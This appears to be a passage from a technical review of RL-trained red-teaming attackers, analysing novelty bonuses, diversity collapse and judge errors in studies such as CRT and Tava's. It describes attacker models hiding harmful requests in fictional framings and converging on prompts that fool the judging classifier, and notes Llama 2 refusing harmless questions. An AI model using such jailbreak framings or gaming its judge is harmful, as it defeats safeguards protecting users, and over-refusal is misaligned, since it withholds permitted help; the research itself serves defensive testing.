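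Nearest neighbours do not help with prompts that use the same trick on different subjects, because the embedding may still place them far apart.

### Why BLEU already penalises copies

CRT's n-gram bonus needs this repair less. BLEU takes the best match for each n-gram, so a growing history does not dilute the similarity score of an exact copy. Zhao and colleagues give this as their reason for changing only the embedding bonus.

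Even so, BLEU only partly measures similarity to the nearest earlier prompt, because the matching phrases can come from different prompts, as they did for the cat-and-horse question. A large history probably contains most common phrases, so ordinary prompts would get similarly low bonuses, and odd wording would be the easiest way to earn a higher one.

Repeating an outlier word for word immediately removes most of the attacker's n-gram bonus, while rewording it avoids this loss and barely lowers the averaged embedding bonus. Stagnation in CRT would therefore most likely appear as a stream of paraphrases of one unusual idea, which would score highly on a purely lexical measure of diversity.

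### Adding, constraining or multiplying

Even a well-behaved novelty bonus can count for more than a successful attack, depending on how the reward combines the two. The invented prompts below have novelty scores from 0 to 2 because CRT has two novelty terms, which are shifted here so that 0 means a complete repeat. For multiplication, the scores are halved so that they range from 0 to 1.

| Test prompt | Judge's score | Novelty | Added | Multiplied |
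|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reliable, familiar | 0.95 | 0.3 | 1.25 | 0.143 |
| B: fairly reliable, newer | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1.65 | 0.338 |
| C: fails, very new | 0.05 | 1.8 | 1.85 | 0.045 |

When the judge's score and novelty are added at equal weights, the attacker gains from giving up success whenever novelty rises by more than the judge's score falls. C therefore gets the highest reward, although it is useless as an attack. B would win if the judge's score had a weight between about 1.3 and 3, and A would win above 3. The weight has to fall within a range that depends on the available prompts and is unknown in advance. A resistant target makes this problem worse, because if nearly every prompt scores close to zero, the judge's scores barely differ and novelty determines the ranking. CRT's success rate did drop sharply when Zhao and colleagues tested it on more resistant chat models.

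Rewarding novel failures can be useful, though. Adding the novelty bonus to the reward for success gives an attacker that has not yet found a working prompt an incentive to try different ones.

Zhao and colleagues replace the fixed weight with a constraint. The attacker maximises novelty while keeping the judge's average score at or above a threshold, say 0.7. The algorithm enforces this by adjusting a weight on the judge's score, which starts at 1 and changes after each batch. If a batch averages 0.5, the weight rises by about 4 percent at their learning rate, ignoring momentum. If a batch averages more than 0.7, the weight falls. The reward is still a sum, but the algorithm adjusts the weight toward the value that produces the chosen average score.

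Because the constraint applies to the average, some failed prompts are still worth writing. With only these three prompts, and without the KL and entropy terms, the weight would settle near 1.3. The attacker would write B thirteen times out of fourteen and C once, for an average of exactly 0.70.

This also weakens one of Zhao and colleagues' arguments for the method. They want to treat attacks that score 0.96 and 0.83 equally, because the judge is imperfect and the difference means little. A threshold for each prompt would do that, but with a threshold for the average, the 0.96 prompt still gets more reward whenever the weight is above zero. Its higher score also helps offset a failed prompt elsewhere in the average.

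Hong and colleagues suggest that another constrained method, EIPO, might keep novelty bonuses from dominating training. It prioritizes the main reward over other objectives, such as novelty.

In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) still add the bonus to the main reward, but cap it at a fraction of that reward. They train models on mathematics problems, and their bonus measures how improbable a response is under the model's own distribution, without using a history. In the table, capping the bonus at the judge's score would give C a total of 0.10 and put B first with 1.50. Capping it at half the score would put A first. A cap would stop an attacker from earning high totals with novel attacks that fail, but someone would still have to choose its size.

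Because the reward multiplies score by novelty, the same increase in novelty adds more reward when a prompt scores higher. Trading score for novelty raises the reward only if novelty rises by a larger factor than the score falls, so a prompt with half the score must be more than twice as novel. B scores about a fifth lower than A but is three times as novel, so its reward is much higher. C's novelty adds almost nothing because it is multiplied by a score of 0.05.

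Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, chose to multiply quality and diversity because the two are on different scales, and the larger one can dominate a sum. Doubling all the novelty scores in the table would increase C's lead under addition, but under multiplication it would double every total and keep the order the same.

Beutel and colleagues multiply four terms, for success, resemblance to an example attack, novelty and length, so that the attacker does not "give up on any one". But if one term is near zero, the reward is near zero whatever the others are. If every prompt fails, novelty therefore no longer guides the attacker when guidance is needed. Beutel and colleagues found that rewards close to zero hurt training, so they kept the length term between 0.5 and 1.

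Such a floor also changes the exchange rate. Adding a constant to every novelty score can change the ranking when the terms are multiplied, but not when they are added. If novelty in the table ran from 0.5 to 1, A would score 0.546 and B 0.544, so the attacker would again earn more reward for the familiar prompt.

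## Training records of attackers without a novelty bonus

We can predict mathematically that an attacker rewarded only for success will concentrate on a few prompts, but not how much a real attacker will narrow its range of prompts before training ends. Several teams have recorded this narrowing while training attackers without a novelty bonus.

### Lowering the KL penalty

Perez and colleagues first fine-tuned their attacker on questions that had already drawn offensive replies. They then used reinforcement learning to train three versions, each with a different weight $\alpha$ on the KL penalty. Among other metrics, they measured variety by Self-BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises with repetition, and by the share of three-word sequences that were unique.

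| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Fine-tuned attacker | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha=0.4$ | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha=0.35$ | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha=0.3$ | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Paid human testers | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

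At $\alpha=0.4$, reinforcement learning barely reduced variety beyond the reduction from fine-tuning. At 0.35, the share of unique sequences nearly halved, although the penalty was only about a fifth weaker relative to the reinforcement-learning loss. Such a large drop is plausible because the penalty's weight appears in the denominator of an exponent in the formula for the best policy.

At 0.3, 78 percent of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the attacker mostly asked variants of one hypothetical question. It drew eleven times as many offensive replies per question as the untrained attacker, but most of those replies probably exposed the same weakness.

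An attacker can also collapse onto prompts that don't work. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, rewarded an attacker for drawing toxic text from GPT-2-xl and for keeping the prompts within each batch dissimilar. About 31 percent of GPT-2-xl's completions were toxic. Without the reward for dissimilarity, the attacker wrote prompts made up almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of the completions were toxic. Maximising success alone can't explain this. A different classifier scored the final results, so the attacker may have learned to fool the classifiers that supplied its reward.

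### Training the attacker and target together

A prompt that works against a fixed target will keep working. If the target instead learned to refuse that prompt, the attacker would have to find others, which might preserve variety without a novelty bonus.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced AdvGRPO, which trains the attacker and the target with GRPO, switching between them every ten steps. The paper reports that the attacks still narrowed to a small set of framings.

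AdvGRPO's reward contains no diversity term. Its largest part measures how far the target's response fulfils the harmful request. A second part, with half the weight, measures the prompt's coherence, its faithfulness to the request and how well it follows the strategy in the attacker's instructions. Attackers that reason before writing also get a score for focused reasoning. None of these scores depends on earlier prompts. The second part might have narrowed the attacker's range of prompts, because it rewards keeping to a given strategy, and Bullwinkel and colleagues did not try training with several sets of instructions.

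Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the attacker's entropy up in a simpler experiment. They trained only the attacker, for 200 steps, against GPT-4.1. Without either method, the attacker succeeded 83.9 percent of the time and nearly always presented the request as part of a crime novel or thriller. An entropy bonus on the first five tokens raised the average embedding distance between prompts for the same request from 0.30 to 0.34, but success fell to 73.4 percent. When they raised the bonus's maximum weight from 0.1 to 0.15, the attacker's text became incoherent. The other method, which rebalances each update to hold entropy steady, left the distance at 0.30.

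The researchers read samples of the prompts and found that the entropy bonus had mainly changed the setting of the story. The attacker might use a documentary or a training course instead of a novel, but it still hid the request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario. The experiment has no figures for the untrained attacker, so it does not show how much training had reduced variety.

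Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, got a more encouraging result, also without a diversity term. They trained a single model to play both attacker and target. The attacker received a different request each time and rewrote it. When they trained the attacker alone against a fixed target, its prompts became steadily less diverse, and GPT-4o assigned 86.3 percent of them to a single tactic out of 35. When the target trained too, no tactic accounted for more than 30 percent.

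However, a changing target was not enough by itself to keep the attacker diverse. In the main version, the model reasoned privately before writing each prompt. When Liu and colleagues removed that step, the attacker became the least diverse of all, even though the target was still learning. Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers often narrowed even while a single target trained alongside them, and that narrowing was more likely when only the attacker trained. They gave no diversity figures for either case.

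### Attack diversity retention

The most detailed records come from two studies by Chris Tava at Microsoft. In the first, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava tried to reproduce the narrowing in AdvGRPO with a simpler reward of 1 for a successful prompt and 0 for a failed one.

The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, and the target was the smaller Phi-4-mini. For each update, the attacker wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful requests from a public benchmark. The target answered, a classifier judged the answers, and GRPO adjusted the attacker. After every second attacker update, Tava trained the target to refuse a sample of the prompts that had worked. Tava did three runs, each with 24 attacker updates and 12 target updates.

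To track variety, Tava had the attacker write eight prompts for each of 26 other requests after every update. If $d_b(u)$ is the average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the embeddings of the prompts for request $b$ after $u$ updates, attack diversity retention is

$$\text{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

A retention of 1 means that the prompts for each request are as spread out as they were before training. In the second run, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, so retention was 0.137/0.228, or 0.60. Tava counted a retention below 0.75 as a reduction in diversity if its 95 percent interval was also below 0.75 and the attacker was still effective.

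| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early retention | 1.41 (update 1) | 1.66 (update 2) | 1.01 (update 1) |
| Retention at the final check | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Final retention, adjusted for length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Requests on which the first prompt succeeded, before and after training | 4% → 85% | 0% → 58% | 0% → 77% |

The final figures come from an extra set of prompts that Tava collected after training. All success figures come from prompts sent to the original target, so the target's own learning does not affect these figures.

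The trade-off between success and variety did not appear until several updates into training. After eight updates, the attacker in run 1 succeeded on its first prompt for 42 percent of requests, and its retention was still 1.08. A developer who stopped there might have concluded that training on success alone does not reduce variety. Retention first fell below 0.75 between updates 10 and 12 in the three runs, but it still fluctuated after that. In run 1, it rose from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates before falling again.

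Tava ended training for budget reasons, but only after seeing that all three runs were below the threshold. Stopping then can make a decline look more certain than it is. However, the three runs ended at very similar values, so it is less likely that they were low by chance.

Some of the decline comes from longer prompts. Even before training, the embedding model placed long prompts closer together than short ones, and by the end the attacker's prompts were 1.2 to 2.1 times as long as at the start. Comparing prompts of similar length removes about a fifth of the decline. After this adjustment, the upper ends of the intervals all lie between 0.75 and 1.

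### Narrower prompts with a broader mix of strategies

The attackers in these runs collapsed less than the one that kept using the word "invisible". Tava defined near-duplicates as prompts for the same request with a similarity above 0.95. Their share rose from at most 4.5 percent to between 13 and 21 percent, so most prompts were still distinct.

Tava also sorted the successful prompts into families of strategy, such as role play or a claim of authority. Across the three runs, the share of successful prompts that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical rose from 14 percent in the first three updates to 63 percent in the last three. By the last update, this family made up 79 percent of successes in run 1 but only 32 percent in run 3, where three other families each made up at least 17 percent. Yet both runs ended with a retention of 0.63.

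In one of the three runs, the prompts became more alike while the mix of strategies became more even. In the follow-up study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured the mix by summing the squares of the strategy families' shares. This index fell from 0.400 to 0.277, which is equivalent to going from 2.5 equally common families to 3.6. Over the same period, the average distance between prompts of the same family for the same request fell from 0.208 to 0.130.

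A drop in retention does not necessarily mean the attacker is using fewer strategies. The family labels are rough because the embedding model that measured retention also assigned them, by matching each prompt to the nearest of seven short descriptions, and no person checked the labels.

### Six possible causes

In the follow-up study, Tava looked for the source of the narrowing by training three more attackers and reanalysing the records of the three earlier runs. One new attacker trained against a target that also trained, one against a frozen target, and one against a target that also trained, but with the attacker's learning rate halved.

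| Possible cause | How it would narrow the attacker | What Tava found |
|---|---|---|
| Target adaptation | The target learns to refuse most prompts, so few kinds still work | Not required, because the attacker also narrowed against a frozen target |
| Success edge | Some kinds of prompt succeed more often than others | Present in all three runs |
| Reward reinforcement | Training makes successful kinds of prompt more common, so they earn still more reward | Fits the records, but untested |
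| Training-example limit | Each update uses at most 512 prompts, and the selection could be skewed | Ruled out, because the selected prompts resembled the rest |
| Update size | A few very large updates push the attacker into a narrow region | Not the main cause, because the half-rate attacker narrowed through small updates |
| Measurement | Longer prompts look more alike to the embedding model | Explains part of the decline |

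Retention after 12 updates differed greatly between the runs, but much of the difference had gone by update 24:

| | Frozen target | Training target | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention after 12 updates | 0.496 | 0.891 | 0.995 |
| Retention after 24 updates | 0.519 | 0.552 | 0.705 |
| Attack success rate after 12 updates | 61% | 50% | 16% |
| Attack success rate after 24 updates | 67% | 84% | 53% |

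Tava concludes that training the target delayed narrowing by about six updates but did not prevent it. The half-rate attacker kept almost all its variety at first, but it had also learned much less. When Tava compared the runs at similar success rates (40 to 60 percent), the half-rate attacker's retention of variety was between those of the other two.

The size of the delay is doubtful because there was only one run of each kind. The runs with a frozen and a training target had identical settings for the first two updates, because the target does not train until after the second, yet their retention already differed by 0.16 through chance alone. The run with the training target also narrowed unusually late. Its retention first fell below 0.75 at update 16, whereas the three earlier runs, which also had training targets, reached that point at updates 12, 10 and 11. The frozen-target run reached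 it at update 10, so the earlier runs show little or no delay. The frozen-target run had narrowed further by update 12 than any of the others, but its first two updates were also unusually large, which may have given it a head start.

The finding that the attacker narrowed against a frozen target is better supported, because Liu and colleagues saw the same thing. Their attacker stayed varied when the target was being trained, but Tava's did not. Tava's target was trained for only about 12 small optimisation steps at a time, and Tava acknowledges that stronger or more frequent training might have had a different effect. The private reasoning in Liu and colleagues' method may also explain some of the difference.

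### How success can feed on itself

For each new prompt, Tava found the most similar prompt that the attacker had written for the same request one update earlier. The new prompt was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if the earlier prompt had succeeded than if the earlier prompt had failed. This gap was about the same whether the target was frozen or had just trained. It does not simply reflect some requests being easier than others, because the comparison is between prompts for the same request.

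An attacker that favours prompts like its earlier successes will therefore earn more reward. The successful prompts were also more alike than the attacker's prompts overall after each of the 72 updates in the three earlier runs. Learning from them narrows the range of prompts the attacker writes, and the next batch comes from that narrower range.

The records of how prompts began show the possible size of this effect. In updates 7 to 12 of the run with a training target, prompts with the most common four-word opening succeeded 35 percent of the time, and the others 21 percent. If half of a group of 16 prompts has the opening, the group's mean reward is about 0.28 and its standard deviation about 0.45. GRPO then gives the prompts with the opening an average advantage of $(0.35-0.28)/0.45$, or about 0.16, and the others about −0.16. The 0.16 figure is consistent with the average advantages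 of 0.07 to 0.28 that Tava recorded for prompts with the opening around that time.

One such push is small, but repeated pushes can compound. If each update raised the odds of the opening by a third, an opening used in half the prompts would be used in about 95 percent of them after ten updates. In Tava's run, the most common opening appeared in 7 to 16 percent of the prompts in updates 7 to 11, and in 83 to 88 percent in updates 21 to 24.

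In the last six updates, prompts with the opening succeeded 62 percent of the time and those without it 52 percent, but the attacker had almost stopped writing the second kind. As in the earlier example of prompts that score 0.95 and 0.90, a small difference in reward led the attacker to abandon good prompts. At Tava's KL weight of 0.005, a reward gap of 0.10 would give odds of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, to 1 in favor of the higher-scoring prompt under the formula for the best policy.

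Tava does not call this a proven cause. An attacker that keeps using one kind of prompt may get better at it, so the narrowing may have caused part of the higher success rate. Tava also did not measure whether an update made particular successful prompts more probable. If updates did this, prompt families that were over-represented among the successes should have become more common in the next batch. The correlations were close to zero in the three earlier runs (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01) and higher in the three new runs (0.30 to 0.65).

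The source of the advantage is also unknown. The target may be more vulnerable to some kinds of prompt, or the judge may too often score those kinds as successful. In the second case, the attacker would be converging on prompts that the judge misclassifies. Both studies used the same judge and embedding model, and neither checked the judge's verdicts with a second classifier or human review.

### What a novelty bonus would have to overcome

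Based on these records, the two kinds of novelty bonus would probably respond very differently to this narrowing. In the second study, embedding distances fell by between 29 and 48 percent, but the overlap in three-word sequences between prompts for the same request barely changed. Tava explains that such prompts shared few sequences to begin with, so diversity by this measure was already near its maximum. In the experiment by Perez and colleagues, by contrast, the repetition was obvious from the words alone. An n-gram bonus might therefore have helped with the repeated "invisible" question but done much less for Tava's attackers. It would probably have detected their common opening, but four words are a small part of a prompt several hundred characters long.

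An embedding bonus targets the right kind of similarity, but it might have been too weak to offset the advantage of the most common opening, which raised success by 5 to 16 percentage points. If novelty had the same weight as the judge's score, as in CRT, a prompt without the opening would need a novelty score 0.05 to 0.16 higher to earn the same average reward. Prompts for the same request were only 0.21 apart on average before training, and about 0.11 apart afterwards in the two runs at the full learning rate. These differences are about as large as the advantage they would have to offset.

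Tava did not test this, because both studies rewarded only success, and the second set the novelty weight to zero in every run. Tava suggests adding a reward for differences between prompts and checking whether retention rises while success stays the same. Bullwinkel and colleagues also propose a novelty reward, but they want it to compare strategies, because changes in wording had not helped their attacker find new strategies.

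## The first controlled test of the novelty bonus

In 2024, Hong and colleagues made much the same comparison that Tava proposes, when they introduced CRT at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They trained attackers with and without the novelty bonuses and kept most other settings the same. The models were small and easy to provoke, even by 2024 standards.

### Five methods and three targets

Every attacker was the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 137 million parameters. Hong and colleagues used it in five ways:

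| Method | Training | What guided the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | none | an instruction to provoke a toxic reply |
| Few-shot | none | a similar instruction, plus example prompts, chosen mainly from the zero-shot prompts that had worked best |
| RL | PPO | the judge's score and the KL penalty |
| RL+TDiv | PPO | the same as RL, plus a reward for varied responses from the target |
| CRT | PPO | the same as RL, plus the two novelty bonuses and the entropy bonus |

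The first three methods come from Perez and colleagues, and RL+TDiv is based on the work of Casper and colleagues.

In the text-continuation task, the attacker received the first four words of a film review and added up to ten tokens. The target was GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews. In the instruction-following task, the attacker received a numbered list of three instructions from a public dataset and wrote the fourth, using up to 20 tokens. The targets were GPT2-alpaca, a GPT-2 model trained to follow instructions, and Dolly-v2-7B, which has about seven billion parameters. Hong and colleagues ran each method with three random seeds.

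### Counting only the prompts that work

Hong and colleagues used the same public hate-speech classifier to reward the attackers and to score the results. They calculated the success rate over all the prompts an attacker generated during training, so an attacker that learns quickly scores higher than one that reaches the same final success rate slowly.

Hong and colleagues measured diversity only among prompts whose responses reached a toxicity threshold, and they repeated the measurement across a range of thresholds. At a threshold of 0.5, for example, a prompt counts only if the judge gives its response at least a 0.5 probability of being toxic. Without a threshold, CRT could score well by writing novel prompts that fail to elicit toxic responses, since the bonuses reward those too.

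The number of prompts above a threshold varies greatly between methods, and SelfBLEU tends to measure more overlap in a larger set. To correct for this, Hong and colleagues drew 100 random samples of 100 prompts from each set, calculated the SelfBLEU diversity and embedding diversity of each sample, and averaged the results.

This correction also hides how many different prompts an attacker found. Suppose an attacker writes 500 different prompts equally often. In a random sample of 100, about 82 would have no exact copy in the sample, so the attacker would look almost as varied as one with 50,000 different prompts. A count of unique prompts would distinguish the two, and Hong and colleagues included one in some later experiments.

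### More variety, and sometimes more success

In text continuation, CRT succeeded about as often as the other trained attackers, and its successful prompts were more diverse on both measures. In instruction following, it was again more diverse, and it also succeeded more often than plain RL against both targets. Hong and colleagues then tried three more targets:

| Target | Prompts | Success of CRT compared with plain RL | Diversity of CRT compared with plain RL |
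|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 trained on film reviews | 100,000 | similar | higher |
| GPT2-alpaca | 40,000 | higher | higher |
| Dolly-v2-7B | 40,000 | higher | higher |
| Vicuna-7B | 120,000 | similar | higher |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 120,000 | similar | higher |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (makes images) | 10,000 | similar | higher |

The gain in diversity is therefore the more consistent result. Plain RL did have high embedding diversity against GPT2-alpaca, but few of its prompts passed the higher thresholds. An attacker that has learned little can keep most of its original variety, so the diversity scores are hard to interpret without the success rates.

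The methods differ most in how many unique prompts they produced. Against Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, CRT generated about 50,000 unique prompts whose responses scored above 0.9, while Hong and colleagues reported around 500 for the other methods. However, they counted two prompts as different unless they matched exactly, so "How does a cat differ from a dog?" and "How does a cat differ from a horse?" would count as two. The 50,000 prompts could therefore contain far fewer ideas.

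Hong and colleagues selected nine prompts from each trained attacker in the Dolly runs. Seven of the nine from plain RL amount to the same question, whereas the nine from CRT are all different. But at least five of CRT's prompts are about sex, and five break off in mid-sentence. Hong and colleagues noticed that CRT sometimes exploited Dolly's tendency to continue an unfinished sentence instead of treating it as an instruction. Both bonuses would count unfinished sentences on different subjects as novel, even though the sentences all exploit the same weakness.

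### Why searching more widely might raise success

The novelty bonus raised the attacker's success rate in instruction following, even though it also rewards novel prompts that fail. Hong and colleagues suggest that this happened because working prompts are harder to find in that task, so the attacker benefits more from searching widely.

They did not test this explanation, but a rough calculation shows how it could work. Suppose one in 2,000 of the untrained attacker's prompts succeeds. At 128 prompts per batch, it would have about one success every 16 batches. In the other batches, the judge's scores would all be low and give the attacker little guidance. A novelty bonus would keep moving it away from prompts it had already tried, so it might find a productive kind of prompt sooner and have more of its 40,000 attempts left to exploit it.

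The plain RL runs against GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct fit this account. The four seeds Hong and colleagues report ended with 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 unique prompts above the 0.9 threshold. In two runs, the attacker found prompts that worked but had little variety. In the other two, its prompts stayed varied but it did not find successful ones. Without a bonus, finding a working prompt seems to depend partly on luck.

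These runs also suggest that three seeds are too few for the main experiments. One of the four runs found more than a hundred times as many unique prompts as any of the others. A set of three could easily miss a run like that, or include it and give a misleading average.

The higher success rate may not require a memory of earlier prompts, either. RL+TDiv compares outputs only within the current batch, yet it succeeded about as often as CRT in instruction following. Against Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, it succeeded more often than CRT, mostly by repeating identical prompts.

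### Memory or randomness?

Hong and colleagues tested several alternatives in the text-continuation task to see whether a simpler change to training would produce the same variety. CRT had no advantage in success on that task, so these experiments help explain its diversity but not its higher success elsewhere.

The first experiment varied the weight of the KL penalty in plain RL, using 0, 0.001 and 0.1. Raising the weight increased diversity but reduced success, and no setting matched CRT on both. The formula for the best policy suggests why. If the reference model writes a working prompt once in a million attempts, the best policy at a weight of 0.1 succeeds only about 2 percent of the time. At 0.001 it would succeed almost every time, but it would strongly favour the highest-scoring prompts.

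Hong and colleagues next trained plain RL at sampling temperatures of 1.0 and 2.0, above the 0.7 used in their main experiments. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the more probable tokens. If one token is 100 times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is 10 times as likely at 2 and about 720 times as likely at 0.7. Diversity rose with temperature but stayed well below CRT's, even at 2.0. Training may partly cancel the effect of a higher temperature, because an attacker can learn to favor its likely tokens more strongly.

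Finally, they tested CRT's three bonuses separately and in combination:

- The entropy bonus slightly increased success and embedding diversity but did not change SelfBLEU diversity.
- The n-gram bonus increased both kinds of diversity.
- Adding the embedding bonus also improved diversity, and the three bonuses together gave the highest diversity, with success similar to that of the other combinations.

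Hong and colleagues conclude that methods with a memory cover more than methods without one, but the experiments don't isolate memory. Unlike the entropy bonus, the novelty bonuses use the history and measure how similar the texts are, and they also have a hundred times the weight. The tests of larger entropy weights don't rule out weight as the explanation, because Hong and colleagues ran them within CRT, where the novelty bonuses could have hidden any effect. A cleaner test would use the same two similarity measures throughout and compare each prompt either with the full history or with the current batch alone.

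### Why varied responses did not mean varied prompts

RL+TDiv comes closest to that test, because it rewards differences within a batch and keeps no history. Hong and colleagues describe it as rewarding diversity among the target's responses, measured by the distances between their embeddings. RL+TDiv produced less diverse prompts than CRT in every text experiment.

The Dolly examples show how this can happen. Eight of the nine RL+TDiv prompts are the same crude question, one with a word repeated, and Dolly gives a different answer each time. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get many different responses. An attacker rewarded for varied responses can therefore repeat a question as long as the answers keep changing.

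More surprisingly, CRT's toxic responses from Dolly were also more diverse than RL+TDiv's, although only RL+TDiv had a reward for diverse responses. Hong and colleagues think this is because RL+TDiv's reward doesn't take earlier batches into account. If an attacker can draw 128 different responses from the target, it can fill one batch with them, earn a high reward, and then earn the same reward by drawing the same responses in the next batch. After 40,000 prompts, it would still have only 128 different responses.

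However, the baseline may not be quite the method that Casper and colleagues proposed, which rewarded differences between the attacker's prompts, not the target's responses. An attacker that filled a batch with one question would earn almost none of that reward. The Dolly examples repeat a question, which suggests that Hong and colleagues did reward varied responses, as they say. If so, their results show a weakness of rewarding varied responses, but they are not a direct test of the original method.

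Casper and colleagues' results suggest that the original method also narrows the range of prompts, though less severely. In one experiment, they trained attackers to make a version of GPT-3 state falsehoods. Without the diversity reward, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical. With it, the prompts varied in wording but were mainly about American party politics, and the researchers acknowledge that some collapse remained. A bonus that compares prompts only within a batch can discourage exact repetition but still let the attacker stay on one subject throughout training.

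### Comparing the judge with GPT-4

An attacker that trains on a judge's scores may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, and a wider search could find more of them. Hong and colleagues checked for this by comparing the judge's toxicity scores for Dolly's responses with those of two other classifiers. The correlations were 0.95 and 0.92. But such classifiers can share mistakes, and the attackers could exploit these without lowering the correlations.

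A comparison with GPT-4 is more informative. GPT-4 labelled 3,000 responses from each method as toxic or not, and Hong and colleagues compared its labels with the judge's, using a threshold of 0.5:

| | Judge: not toxic | Judge: toxic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: not toxic | 52.0% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4: toxic | 3.6% | 23.6% |

The judge and GPT-4 disagree on about a quarter of the responses, although the paper describes their agreement as high. The judge labeled 44.5 percent of the responses toxic, and GPT-4 labeled nearly half of those non-toxic.

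It is unclear whether the judge mainly flagged responses that GPT-4 labeled non-toxic or missed responses that GPT-4 labeled toxic. Hong and colleagues report a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.94 for the judge. Precision is normally the share of flagged responses that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic responses that are flagged. By these definitions, the table gives 0.53 and 0.87. The published figures match those for the "not toxic" label, but with precision and recall swapped. One possible explanation is that the table's axes are swapped. In that case, GPT-4 would have rejected only 13 percent of the judge's hits, but the judge would have missed nearly half of the responses that GPT-4 labeled toxic.

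This is plausible because GPT-4's instructions defined toxicity very broadly, to include sexual, violent, impolite and scary text. Either way, the comparison pools responses from different methods, so it can't show whether CRT benefited from the judge's mistakes more than the other attackers did.

### The 196 hits against Llama 2

The best-known result comes from a separate test on Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had trained with human feedback to avoid toxic replies. Meta had reported that a toxicity classifier scored none of the model's responses to a standard set of prompts as toxic. Hong and colleagues used the same classifier, and CRT found 196 prompts that drew responses the classifier scored as toxic.

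Hong and colleagues took this as evidence that CRT can find failures that fixed datasets miss. They published 14 different examples, with toxicity scores from 51 to 99 percent, but these examples make the result look much weaker. In 13 of them, the model objects to the question or to something it assumes. It often says the question makes no sense, even when the question is ordinary. The highest score went to a response saying that cats cannot be friends with humans because they lack the mental and emotional abilities. In another response, the model declines to discuss college football, saying it is not a real or safe sport. The remaining response politely repeats the contents of a muddled prompt.

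These answers are wrong and unhelpful, but few readers would call them toxic. The closest to toxic is a response claiming that a Chinese cook has no personal life, which would be demeaning if someone meant it. But the claim seems to be a clumsy explanation for not answering.

The standard system prompt that Hong and colleagues gave Llama 2 probably encouraged such replies. This text, which comes before every user's message, instructed the model to explain why a question made no sense instead of answering incorrectly. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 250 harmless questions that contained alarming words or touched on sensitive subjects. With its original system prompt, the model fully refused 38 percent of them and partly refused another 21.6 percent. It also called sensible questions "not meaningful", including one about blowing up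 a balloon. Without the system prompt, the full and partial refusal rates fell to 14 and 15.6 percent.

The classifier's training may explain why it scored these replies as toxic. It learned from *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of about 274,000 short statements about 13 minority groups, half of them toxic. Over 98 percent of the statements contain no slurs or swear words, so the classifier has to recognise demeaning claims from their meaning. A typical example is the claim that some group lacks intelligence or feelings, and the classifier may have reacted to the same pattern when the subject was cats.

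The number of mistakes among the 196 hits is unknown. Hong and colleagues chose the examples, so they may not be typical, though researchers usually pick examples that support their case. If 13 in 14 of all the hits were objections like these, only about 14 other responses would remain.

The hits are also few enough that judge error could explain them. If this run had 40,000 prompts, like the other instruction-following runs, 196 hits is a success rate of 0.49 percent. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 200 would produce about as many false hits. The attacker also earned reward for every false hit, so training would have pushed it to produce more. Probably most of the 196 hits, and perhaps nearly all of them, are judge errors.

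The prompts vary in subject, from pets and parents to medicine and sport. But if the judge was mistaken, CRT had mostly found one quirk of Llama 2 and one weakness of the classifier, then repeated the combination on new subjects, which both novelty bonuses would reward.

A judge that recognised refusals would avoid some of these errors, but even judges built for safety testing vary in how well they do so. *Refusal-Aware Red Teaming* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared five such judges on a public dataset and reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranging from 80 to 96 percent. MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, reported that Hong's team wanted to try a large language model as the judge in future work.

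Even if all 196 hits were genuine, they would show only that CRT can find failures in Llama 2. Hong and colleagues do not report a run against Llama 2 without the novelty bonuses, so it is unknown how many hits plain RL would have found.

### Sixteen people and 100 prompts

Hong and colleagues also asked 16 people to spend five minutes each trying to get toxic responses from Llama 2. The participants were the researchers themselves and their colleagues. None of the 100 prompts they wrote drew a response with a toxicity score above 0.5. Hong and colleagues consider this a sign of the strength of automated red-teaming, and MIT CSAIL announced that the technique had "outperformed human testers".

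The numbers don't support that claim. At CRT's success rate of 0.49 percent, 100 prompts would produce no hits about 61 percent of the time:

$$(1-0.0049)^{100}\approx 0.61.$$

Even if the participants had been exactly as good as CRT, the most likely result was the one Hong and colleagues observed. At CRT's success rate, the participants would have needed about 610 prompts to have a 95 percent chance of at least one hit. A group with a true success rate of 3 percent, six times CRT's, would still have about a 5 percent chance of finding nothing in 100 attempts.

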